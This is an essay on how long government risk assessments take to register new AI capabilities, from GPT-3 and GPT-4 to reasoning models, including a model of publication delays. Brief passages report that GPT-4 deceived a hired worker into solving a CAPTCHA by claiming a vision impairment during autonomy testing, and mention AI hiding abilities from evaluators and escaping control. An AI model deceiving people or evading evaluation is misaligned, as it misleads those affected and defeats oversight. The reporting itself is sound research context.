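# How long official government assessments take to register new AI capabilities

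## What is being compared, and how is the delay measured?

Governments publish documents about what artificial intelligence can do and what harm it might cause, including national risk registers, intelligence assessments, test results, scientific reviews, strategies and draft laws. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, and occasionally one can do something earlier models could not. The *assessment lag* is the time between the release of such a model and the appearance of its new capability in a given official document. Ministers, emergency planners and legislators mostly work from these documents rather than from the models, so a long lag means they may plan for systems that companies have already replaced.

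A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A *capability jump* is a change in what the best models can do that is large enough to alter a risk assessment. Its date is that of a named release. An *official assessment* is a document in which a public body or government-commissioned panel states what AI can do or what risk it poses.

### Four capability jumps

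OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, translate, program and answer questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows GPT-4 scoring in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated US bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. It also lists a rating below the 5th percentile for GPT-4 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

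Eighteen months later that weakness was gone. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first *reasoning model*, which is a model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Using more computing power at the time of use improves such a model's answers. OpenAI (2024) reported that its reasoning models reached the 89th percentile in Codeforces contests and scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time.

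An *AI agent* pursues a goal over many steps by using software such as a browser or a terminal. No single date marks the arrival of agents. Within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, hobbyists were running it in a loop with a program called Auto-GPT, usually with little result. Anthropic let its model Claude operate a computer's mouse and keyboard from October 2024, OpenAI launched the browsing agent Operator in January 2025, and agents that write software spread through the rest of that year.

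The latest of the four jumps is the ability to hack without human guidance. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave more than fifty organisations access so that they could repair important software before anyone attacked it.

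### The documents and how often they appear

A *risk register* lists the emergencies that a state plans for and scores each by likelihood and impact. Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a secret assessment and comes out every one to three years. An *intelligence threat assessment* describes what a country's spy agencies regard as the main dangers to it. The American one goes to Congress once a year. A *scientific synthesis* reviews published research on behalf of governments. The best-known example, the International AI Safety Report, came out in full in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

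*Technical evaluations* are timed to model releases rather than a fixed schedule. A government laboratory such as the UK's AI Security Institute tests a named model and reports the results. Sometimes the laboratory gets access to the model before the public does, which is called *pre-release testing*.

Strategies and bills have no schedule. A *strategy* sets out what a government intends to do, and tends to appear when a new government takes office or a minister wants one. A *bill* is a draft law, and it can take years to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) points out that policymakers often leave a finished law unchanged for another five to ten years.

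### Three stages of taking in a capability

Officials may mention a capability, assess it or act on it, so a single date is not enough to measure the delay. *First mention* is the date of the first official document that names the capability, with or without analysis. *Substantive assessment* is the date of the first one that reports evidence about the capability and draws a conclusion about risk. *Incorporation* is the date when a strategy, bill, law or emergency plan is changed because of the capability.

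For example, one new sentence in a risk register about AI helping criminals hack into networks would be a first mention. A test report that gives the share of simulated networks a model broke into, and concludes that small hospitals are now in danger, would be a substantive assessment. If the health ministry then rewrote its plan for responding to cyberattacks because of that report, that would be incorporation. The stages can come in a different order, because legislators sometimes write rules for a capability that no public body has yet tested.

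There is a case for measuring the delay only to the last stage. Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about AI in robots and other machines, that public statements and preliminary consultations do not end a lag. Only a changed legal duty, a formal review, a funded programme or help that actually arrives would end it. By that test, a risk register entry would not end the lag. This may well be the right test for a factory worker whose job is changing. But if a government takes three years to legislate, a single end date does not show whether it was slow to notice the capability or slow to legislate after assessing it, and these are different problems.

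### Where the clock starts and stops

Mythos Preview shows how much the measured delay depends on the starting date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that came with the model, gives 24 February 2026 as the day when an early version became available for internal use. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards. If a government published its first assessment of such abilities on 30 June, a hypothetical date, the delay would be 18 weeks from internal use, 12 weeks from the announcement and 3 weeks from general release. A fourth possible start, wide use, has no exact date. For agents, the choice between Auto-GPT and Operator moves that start by almost two years.

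The fair starting point depends on the question. A model can be dangerous as soon as it is finished, since thieves or careless staff could do harm with it before outsiders have heard of it. But officials can hardly assess a model they do not know exists, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. With pre-release testing, part of the state can know more than the public does, as when OpenAI gave the American and British AI safety institutes early access to a research version of o1, and when Anthropic let government organisations test Mythos Preview. For most comparisons, the announcement or public release is the sensible start because outsiders can check the date.

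The length of the lag also depends on which end date is used. Every document has a *freeze date*, after which no new evidence is added while lawyers, editors and ministers' offices finish their work on the text. The lag to the freeze date shows how fast the writers took the capability in, while the lag to publication shows when readers could learn of it. Both can be correct, but the lag to publication is longer, so a government's critics will prefer it and its civil servants will prefer the other. Publication is the usual choice because many documents do not give their freeze date.

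### The delay that a calendar produces

Even a perfectly alert body will be late if it publishes on a schedule. Suppose that a document appears every P months and that its text freezes f months before publication. Suppose also that the writers notice every capability jump at once, and that jumps arrive at random times. A jump then waits for the next freeze, which is equally likely to be any distance off between 0 and P months. After the freeze come the f months of production. So the lag is

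L = f + U, where U is uniform between 0 and P.

The average of U is P/2, so the average lag is f + P/2. The lag ranges from f months, for a jump just before a freeze, to f + P months, for a jump just after one.

For a yearly document with a three-month freeze (P = 12, f = 3), the lag averages 9 months and ranges from 3 to 15. One jump in four takes more than a year to appear, even when every edition is on schedule. Likewise, someone who opens the newest edition on a random day is reading a text that froze between 3 and 15 months earlier, 9 on average.

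How much capabilities change in nine months depends on the *doubling time*, the time it takes a measured capability, such as the length of task a model can finish, to double. If that is 6 months (a round figure, though not far from what researchers have measured for hacking), then 9 months is one and a half doublings. Current systems are therefore about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as capable, on that measure, as those the document describes. At the two ends of the range the factor is 1.4 and 5.7. Because growth compounds, long delays raise the average more than short ones lower it, so the average factor over all arrival times is slightly higher, about 3.1.

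| Schedule | P (months) | f (months) | Average lag | Range | Growth during the average lag, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year, short freeze | 6 | 1 | 4 months | 1–7 | 1.6 times |
| Yearly | 12 | 3 | 9 months | 3–15 | 2.8 times |
| Every two years | 24 | 3 | 15 months | 3–27 | 5.7 times |
| Every three years, long freeze | 36 | 6 | 24 months | 6–42 | 16 times |

Writers do not notice every new capability immediately. If r months pass before they have evidence they trust, the average lag becomes r + f + P/2. Delays also add up when one document depends on another. If planners wait for a yearly synthesis before revising a register that is updated every two years, they will be 9 + 15 = 24 months behind on average, provided the two schedules are unrelated.

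The baseline lag for a yearly document is nine months, so only a delay beyond that is evidence about the people who wrote it. A technical evaluation has no schedule to wait for, so its whole lag is working time.

The arithmetic fits a recommendation from the research institute RAND that governments and others track several indicators in real time, an approach closer to quantitative finance than to traditional technology forecasting. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. Real-time tracking would shrink P but would not change r. If the writers of a monthly bulletin need a year to believe the evidence, the bulletin will still be more than a year behind.

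### Old evidence in new documents

A document can name the newest model and still rely on old evidence. *Evidence age* is the time between a document's publication and the dates of the sources it cites for what AI can do. The same idea applies to sources on expert opinion. In the RAND report, for example, Sarma and colleagues drew the views of AI researchers from the most recent large survey available in early 2026. The survey was answered in 2023, and the journal article reporting it came out in October 2025.

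Publication dates understate the age of the evidence, because sources come out some time after the models they study. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) collected 11,628 records of medical research on language models. For the half that named a recognisable model, it measured the time from the release of the newest model in the study to the study's publication. The average rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 in mid-2026. If an official in 2026 cites a medical study published six months earlier, the evidence age is six months by publication date, but the newest model in the study is likely to be around two years old.

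At least in medicine, the time that careful studies take explains little of the delay. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, against 3 months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Trials looked so dated because 62% of them tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families that still receive updates, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found trials no further behind than other designs, though this group included only 22 trials. If official documents resemble medical trials in this respect, which nobody seems to have checked, part of the age of their evidence comes from the choice of what to cite, and a better choice would reduce it.

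A source's lag can also be measured in ability instead of time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) does this with an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The study started with 18,574 papers in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and kept those whose models had a score on the index. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For scale, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released nine months apart.

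The headline figure relies on estimated test dates, since only 18.4% of the full texts state when the test took place. In the 746 papers that give a date and a model with a score, the median gap is 3.52 points, which is in the same direction as the headline figure but about a third as large. The wording of the abstracts is more troubling for official readers, because an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. An adviser who reads only abstracts can easily mistake a result about an old or cheap model for a fact about the technology.

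### Earlier work on the delay

Scholars use the term *pacing problem*, which Reuel and Undheim take from Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant, for cases where a fast-moving technology begins to affect society before regulators have suitable measures in place. Reuel and Undheim give the AI Act as an example. Legislators had to add a clause for general-purpose models halfway through drafting because the original risk tiers had no place for them.

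The *Collingridge dilemma* is that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences, but hard to change once they are visible, because society has come to depend on it. Early assessments therefore rest on thin evidence, so a shorter lag is not always better. Gathering reliable evidence takes time, and a body that mentioned every impressive demonstration within a week would often report claims that proved unreliable.

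Much of this literature describes the gap without timing it. For example, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, includes a complaint by Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. He says the international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop, which he considers far too long. That period isn't counted from the appearance of a new capability, so it doesn't measure the delay.

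Liu comes closer to a method. The paper divides governance lag into an observational part (how long until deployment and its effects become visible), an institutional part (how long until institutions respond) and a distributive part (how long until help reaches the workers and regions affected). Liu proposes to measure the observational part by reporting latency, reporting frequency and the share of deployments that the reports cover, and the institutional part by the time from a verified signal to a review or other real response. Coverage matters for government assessments too, because a government may react within days to the models it tests and miss the others entirely. But Liu gives no values for these measures, and they are meant for machines in workplaces.

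No standard dataset of assessment lags appears to exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the year's main policy events. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo, Barazzutti and colleagues, 2026) codes rules in detail, including how soon a company must report a serious incident, but that deadline doesn't measure how quickly governments act. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, sorts existing collections into incident catalogues, risk taxonomies, policy trackers and historical analogues. None of these categories fits a record of when official documents registered a capability. The few attempts to measure the delay directly are hand-made lists of ten events or fewer, mostly covering laws and standards.

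### What dates cannot settle

Measuring the lags therefore requires reading the documents and dating them one at a time, and the results need careful interpretation. Searching a text for "GPT-4" or "agent" is quick, but finding a keyword doesn't show that the writers understood the capability. A search can also miss a document that describes reasoning models well under another name, such as "inference-time compute". Vague warnings can make recognition seem earlier than it was. If a 2020 register mentioned AI-assisted cyberattacks in general terms, a literal count would credit its writers with foreseeing Mythos Preview by six years. First mentions that predate the capability could be common enough that the second stage, which requires evidence, deserves more weight than the first.

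Secrecy also limits the method, because governments do not publish some assessments, including the internal versions of risk registers. The delay measured from public documents is therefore an upper limit on how long it took for someone in government to learn of a capability. It can still accurately measure how long parliament, local authorities and hospitals had to wait for the information.

Some documents never get a new edition, so their lags have no end date. Leaving them out would remove the slowest bodies from the average and make governments look quicker than they are. It is better to record these lags as minimums. For example, if a 2022 strategy has still not been revised in December 2026, its lag for GPT-4 is "more than 44 months".

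Hindsight has the opposite effect and makes governments look slower. Now that reasoning models are widespread, o1-preview is an easy choice for a list of capability jumps. In September 2024 it was a limited preview for paying users and some developers, without web browsing or file uploads, and OpenAI advised that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term. On the index reported on Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page, it scores 134, compared with 130 for a model Anthropic had released that June, and it entered the ranking in second place. An official could reasonably have waited a few months to see whether the new method would last. A fair test would also need a list of releases that looked just as important at the time but came to little, to show how often waiting was the right decision.

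## How soon did official documents take in GPT-4?

### What GPT-4 changed

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 depended heavily on the task. OpenAI gave both models exams written for people. On the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 88th. In the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, the score rose from roughly the 32nd percentile to at least the 99th. On an advanced high-school calculus exam, GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade and GPT-4 got 4 out of 5. But the two models tied on both advanced high-school English exams, and GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles.

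The difference was less obvious in everyday use. OpenAI asked human raters to compare the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts, and the raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. An official who tried both models for an afternoon could easily have missed how much had changed.

GPT-4's best-known result, a bar exam score in the top tenth, is also its most disputed. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups of people. He placed the model at the 68th percentile of people who sit the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys, but at only the 15th percentile of attorneys on the written parts. Even so, no earlier model had scored close to the middle of the profession overall.

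Some people outside OpenAI had expected such progress. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, tested GPT-3.5 in December 2022 on the exam's multiple-choice section. It answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and reached a passing rate in two subjects. They concluded that a language model would probably pass the section soon, and GPT-4 came out less than three months later. OpenAI itself predicted part of GPT-4's programming score before training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Outsiders couldn't make the same prediction because OpenAI kept the model's size, training data and computing power secret, citing competition and safety.

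GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and more than fifty outside experts tested it before its release in March 2023. According to the system card published with the model, one group of testers, the non-profit Alignment Research Center, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computing power without help. They judged it ineffective, but they had tested early versions and could not train the model further for the task. In one trial, GPT-4 persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Evidence about autonomy was public from the day of release, but it came from the developer, and no government yet had an institute for testing such models.

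### GPT-3, the earlier signal

OpenAI described GPT-3, an earlier model of the same kind, in a paper of 28 May 2020 and opened it to selected developers that June. In one of the paper's experiments, readers tried to tell news articles written by the largest model from articles written by people. They were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* cited this result in its section on disinformation in October 2023, 41 months after OpenAI published it.

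Two large policy documents appeared early in that gap. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, delivered its final report on 1 March 2021. The report warned of AI-made disinformation and AI-assisted hacking, but its main subjects were competition with China, computer chips, and skills in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Britain's National AI Strategy followed in September 2021. In it, ministers promised to take seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, but they did not tie that risk to language models. Neither document reports tests of what a language model could do, so neither gets past the stage of first mention.

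A British policy paper on AI regulation came out in July 2022, more than two years after GPT-3. *The UK Approach to Generative AI*, a legal commentary from Manchester Digital, contrasts it with the March 2023 white paper, which referred directly to models like GPT-3.

A civil servant in 2021 had good reason to doubt that a model like GPT-3 would soon compete with lawyers. Its output was unreliable, and developers had to join a waiting list to use it until November 2021. Even GPT-3.5, a much improved successor, got half of the bar exam questions wrong. The evidence on fake news articles was stronger, because GPT-3 could already write them and OpenAI had measured this ability.

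### Six documents and their dates

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a UK government white paper, a statement of planned policy presented to Parliament. The government also wrote *Frontier AI* (2023) for the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November. The other four documents in the table come from Europol (the EU's police agency), the White House and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table measures time from GPT-3's paper and from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023.

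| Document | Published | After GPT-3 | After GPT-4 | Stage reached for language models | Treatment of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | 26 January 2023 | 32 months | 47 days before | None specific to them | A general method for managing the risks of any AI system |
| Europol, report on ChatGPT | 27 March 2023 | 34 months | 13 days | Substantive assessment, for crime only | Help with fraud, disinformation and hacking |
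| UK government, white paper | 29 March 2023 | 34 months | 15 days | First mention, with some evidence | Coding, summarising, phishing |
| UK government, *Frontier AI* and first two annexes | 25 October 2023 | 41 months | 225 days | Substantive assessment | GPT-4, agents, hacking, biology, loss of control |
| White House, Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 41 months | 230 days | Incorporation | A definition of dangerous abilities, without test results |
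| NIST, Generative AI Profile | 26 July 2024 | 50 months | 500 days | Incorporation | Twelve risks, with suggested actions |

The thirteen days between GPT-4's release and Europol's report understate how long the assessment took. Europol's Innovation Lab had held workshops on how criminals might abuse ChatGPT, mostly using GPT-3.5, and Europol added that GPT-4 could give cybercriminals more effective help. The report came out 117 days after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. That is still quick, probably in part because a police agency could consider only how criminals might use the chatbot.

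President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 commissioned assessments instead of presenting any, so American policy changed before the public could read the evidence behind it. The order defined a class of powerful models by whether they might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control through deception. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

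NIST's framework came out eight weeks after ChatGPT, but it was meant for AI of every kind, from credit scoring to chatbots, so it was of little use to readers worried about language models in particular. Biden's order then gave the agency 270 days to write a companion document on generative AI, and NIST published it on the last day. The 500-day lag after GPT-4's release therefore consists of 230 days before the order and the 270 days it allowed.

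Other official documents were published on their own schedules, including Britain's National Risk Register in August 2023 and the US threat assessment in early 2024. Meanwhile, EU legislators and Chinese regulators were adding rules for models like GPT-4.

### What the British government understood in March 2023

The white paper described language models as a sign of transformative developments to come, and stated that progress over the previous four years had exceeded expectations. It said the models could write code, fix bugs, summarise long documents and find links between genes and illness. One risk it noted was that hackers with little technical skill could use them to run phishing campaigns that deliver malware. It also acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on how the models work or what they could do.

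The paper concluded that regulating language models would be "premature". The UK government planned to regulate uses of AI, rather than the technology itself, through existing regulators such as those for medicine and finance. A chatbot for a clothes shop would face lighter rules than a similar one used in medical diagnosis. The paper acknowledged that a general-purpose model was unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. The government therefore promised to make language models a core focus of its monitoring, and raised the possibility of tracking the computing power used to train them.

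The footnotes show how old the evidence was. To support the statement that language models can write software, officials cited a 2021 research paper and an OpenAI post from the same year about apps built on GPT-3. For the hacking risk, they cited a news article and a security company's post, both about ChatGPT and both from early 2023. GPT-4 had been out for two weeks when the white paper was published, which is very little time to revise any government document. But the text also refers to a commitment made in the Budget, which the Chancellor delivered on 15 March, the day after GPT-4's release. Officials may have drafted that line in advance. If they didn't, they were still adding policy news to the white paper after they had stopped updating its evidence on AI.

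The white paper dated quickly. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, a response to the white paper's consultation, the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) wrote that a lot had happened in AI since March, including growing concern about risks to society as a whole, and that the government knew this well.

### What had changed by October

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Frontier AI* on 25 October 2023, after a panel that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had commented on it. The paper has three annexes. The first, the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), draws on research and interviews from April to September, with contributions from more than fifty experts. The second covers safety and security up to 2025. Its sources include intelligence assessments, according to the accompanying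 announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The government added the third, a report on AI scenarios for 2030, in April 2025.

The approaching summit set a deadline for Annex A, which appeared less than two months after its research ended. It was published 225 days after GPT-4's release, a little less than the nine-month baseline for a yearly document.

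The biggest revision concerned autonomy. The March white paper treated it mainly as a legal problem of who is responsible when a system decides something without a person's express intent. One of its examples was a customer service chatbot. The UK government's October paper gave AI agents their own section. It explained that programmers build a "scaffold" around a model, which prompts it to make a plan, gives it tools such as a web browser, and has it carry out the plan step by step. It named Auto-GPT as the best-known example and noted that such agents often got stuck in loops. The white paper can't be faulted for leaving these agents out, because Auto-GPT was released the day after it was published.

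The October paper's discussion of hacking went well beyond phishing. It said that AI was saving skilled attackers time, for instance by helping to create viruses that change to avoid detection, and that future systems might carry out attacks on their own. But it described the help from current models as limited, because they often invented facts or gave useless answers. Biology, which had received only a passing mention of "AI biosecurity risks" in March, now had its own section. This warned that no study had yet checked whether a chatbot gave would-be weapon makers more help than a search engine did.

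The change on extreme risks was smaller than it looked. The March paper had already named existential risk from AGI as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk for a central risk team to monitor. In October the government set out how such a danger could arise. An AI system would need a disposition to reduce human control, either because someone instructed it to or because training gave it unintended goals, and the ability to overcome countermeasures. Annex A found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but reported that many experts thought it highly unlikely. Most of this reasoning did not depend on GPT-4. Academics had been publishing on the subject for decades, so officials could have written much of it in March if they had been looking at the same literature.

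Officials had also become more careful about companies' claims. Annex A noted that developers ran the most extensive tests, with little peer review, and that many of the people predicting imminent AGI had a commercial interest in it. It reported that GPT-4 placed in the top 11% on a school mathematics test but in the bottom 20% on a harder competition paper. It left open whether the model was reasoning or matching patterns from its training data.

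In seven months the government had moved from first mention to substantive assessment. But the October papers were explicitly not government policy, and the government was still holding off on legislation, as it had been in March.

### A document ahead of events

Parts of the October papers anticipated later developments. The UK government expected rapid progress to continue for several years, and thought advanced general-purpose agents might arrive in the "not too distant future". It described training models to navigate the internet as a promising line of research, fifteen months before OpenAI launched Operator. Its remark about autonomous cyberattacks came 29 months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It also noted that asking a model to think "step by step" greatly improves its mathematics and logic. Reasoning models are based on a similar idea, but the papers presented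 it as a trick for users.

The short-range forecasts were mixed. The UK government expected systems with better planning and memory to be released before 2024. If that meant something like a reasoning model, the forecast was more than eight months too early, as o1-preview came out in September 2024. Annex A also said that agents capable of more than basic tasks would need substantial research, including work on giving them a working memory and the ability to correct their own mistakes. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* made the more cautious forecast that by 2025 generative AI would be more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones.

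The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. It stressed that they were not predictions, and left out largely favourable ones so that policymakers would have something difficult to plan for.

- In "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers combine several systems into highly capable agents in the late 2020s. Some users set them to attack infrastructure, and others cause damage by accident.
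- In "AI disrupts the workforce", large companies sell narrower systems that work as intended but push people out of jobs in some sectors.
- In "AI 'Wild West'", many moderately capable systems feed a wave of fraud, voice cloning and theft of business secrets.
- In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company launches a service that it calls AGI. Testers can't tell whether the system is hiding abilities because it recognises that it is being evaluated.
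- In "AI disappoints", models still struggle with complex reasoning in 2030, and only the few users who have overcome the practical obstacles run semi-autonomous agents.

By late 2026 the last of these scenarios looks far too slow, because reasoning models arrived in 2024 and agents that write software spread during 2025. The first scenario was closer on what agents would be able to do, but its date was too late, and it was wrong about who would get there first, since large companies led. It is unusual for an official text to err in both directions, and probably a sign of honest scenario writing. The scenarios were hard to use in practice because, as Annex A acknowledged, there were no agreed measures for the most dangerous abilities. A planner reading them in 2023 therefore had no set of test results to watch for that would show which scenario was coming true.

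### Months after GPT-4, or years after GPT-3?

Measured from GPT-4's release, governments responded fairly quickly. Within about two weeks, two official documents dealt with language models, and within eight months Britain had published a broad assessment and the United States had changed its policy. In its reply to the white paper consultation, the UK government claimed to be the first to formally publish an assessment of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Europol had assessed language models seven months before the British assessment, but it is an agency rather than a government and looked only at crime, so the UK's claim holds if read narrowly.

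The same documents lagged GPT-3 by about three to four years, and there are signs that ChatGPT's popularity finally prompted officials to act. Europol named the chatbot in the title of its report. The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to build national capability in such models, in a foreign and security policy paper of 13 March 2023. GPT-4 came out the next day, so unless ministers had been told about it privately, they were reacting to something older. In the foreword to the white paper, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that "most of us are only now beginning to understand" AI's potential.

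Reuel and Undheim attribute this to ChatGPT, which let people without technical training try a technology that had been an abstract subject and a tool for experts. Their explanation applies to ministers as well, and it implies that officials would have taken longer to pay attention to an equally capable model without a chat window.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is more generally pessimistic. It argues that states will always be catching up with the previous generation of AI unless they control the pace of progress or invest in anticipating it. The paper draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and AI companies, and government policy in these games tended to be slow and reactive. This is weak evidence about real governments, because it rests on three facilitators' impressions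 of people playing a part. But the Government Office for Science thanked one of the three, Shahar Avin, among the experts who helped with Annex A, which was the kind of investment in anticipating progress that the paper recommends.

The lag differed by risk. For machine-written disinformation it was years, because OpenAI had published a measurement of the relevant ability in 2020. For help with hacking, laboratory work or law, it was months if counted from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which is fairer because GPT-3 was too unreliable to justify much alarm. ChatGPT's popularity seems to explain when officials started work better than it explains what they wrote, since the October papers spend many pages on agents and self-copying AI, which the average ChatGPT user had never seen. The reasoning model o1-preview allows a cleaner test of the effect of popularity, because it was a large jump in capability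 without a comparable surge of public interest.

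## How soon did they take in reasoning models?

Any official who took account of o1-preview during 2024 was probably following the research rather than the news. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works in a similar way, got enormous publicity in January 2025. Within about a week, the chipmaker Nvidia had lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, and President Trump had called the model a wake-up call for American industry. Because the two models were released only four months apart, comparing them is a good way to check how much publicity shortens the lag in official assessments.

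### How a reasoning model works

GPT-4 and similar models first learned to predict text. People then rated their answers, and further training made the models more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rated highly. These models start replying at once and do about as much computing per word for a hard question as for an easy one.

To make a reasoning model, the developer adds a round of training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths exercises or programming tasks that come with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, each time writing out a long series of intermediate steps called a *chain of thought*. A program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. No person has to write or mark the steps, so the developer can repeat this on a very large number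 of problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), OpenAI's o1 improved largely by learning from its own chains of thought in this way.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without the extra training answered "sugar cube", on the grounds that white sugar looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean, and chose the bean. Its reasons for rejecting the other two were muddled, so a correct answer does not show that the chain of thought behind it was sound.

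Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by using more data and computing power in training. A reasoning model gives better answers when it also gets more computing power each time someone uses it, because it can write a longer chain of thought. Researchers call this *inference scaling*.

A cruder form of it is to have a model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that the model is right 60% of the time, independently on each try. The majority of five tries is then right 68% of the time. For a model that is right only 40% of the time, though, the same vote lowers the figure to 32%. Two studies that Bengio cites measured how ability grows when a model produces several answers and picks one, and found a roughly logarithmic relationship:

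score ≈ a + b log C

Here C is the computing power spent on a question, and a and b are constants for a given model and test. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same number of points to the score. In an invented example, a model that scores 50% at one cent per question and 60% at ten cents would score 70% at a dollar.

Reasoning models make official testing harder. GPT-4's exam scores were fairly stable, but a reasoning model's score depends on how much the tester spends on running it, and it can rise after release without any change to the model. Reasoning models also weaken laws that identify powerful models by their training computation.

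### Four announcements in 130 days

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It released the finished version, o1, to paying ChatGPT users on 5 December, the date given in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and to developers on 17 December, the date given on Epoch AI's *o1* page. On Epoch AI's capability index, o1 scores 141, six points above the preview, and it entered the ranking in first place.

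On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced test results for its next reasoning model, o3, which it released in April 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. OpenAI had hidden o1's full chains of thought from users and published little about its training, so R1 gave outside researchers a leading reasoning model they could examine directly. R1 also showed that the method worked for a developer other than OpenAI, which an official could reasonably have doubted in September 2024.

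### How the international report's account changed

The International AI Safety Report is the best official record of how understanding changed over this period, because its writers have revised it several times. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support it. Bengio chairs it, a British and Canadian secretariat runs it, and about thirty countries nominate experts to advise on drafts.

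| Edition | Latest evidence | Published | Time from o1-preview | Treatment of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 118 days before | A weakness of current AI |
| First full report | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 139 days | A promising new route to better models |
| First Key Update | September 2025 or later | 15 October 2025 | 398 days | The main cause of the year's progress |
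| Second full report | November 2025 | February 2026 | 17 months | A mainstream technology |

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described a general consensus that AI fell short of human-level reasoning. It noted that models do better when a user asks them to think step by step. It also said that many researchers were trying to give models slower, more analytic reasoning, and that success could matter for managing risk. The report was up to date, since it listed AlphaFold 3, a biology model that Google DeepMind had announced only nine days before publication.

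But the interim report's account of progress was almost entirely about training. The report mentioned computing at the time of use mainly as an expense. It cited an estimate that OpenAI was spending $700,000 a day on running its models in 2023, and attributed the growth in such spending to the number of users. Bengio's January 2025 edition repeated the estimate but added a second explanation, that companies were also letting models compute for longer to get better results.

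The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 had a freeze date twelve weeks after the release of o1-preview. It discusses o1 in the chapters on how developers build AI, what it can do and what might come next. Its clearest evidence comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 answered 33% correctly in June 2023 and GPT-4o 49% in May 2024. Four months later, o1-preview reached 70%, about the level of people with a doctorate in the subject.

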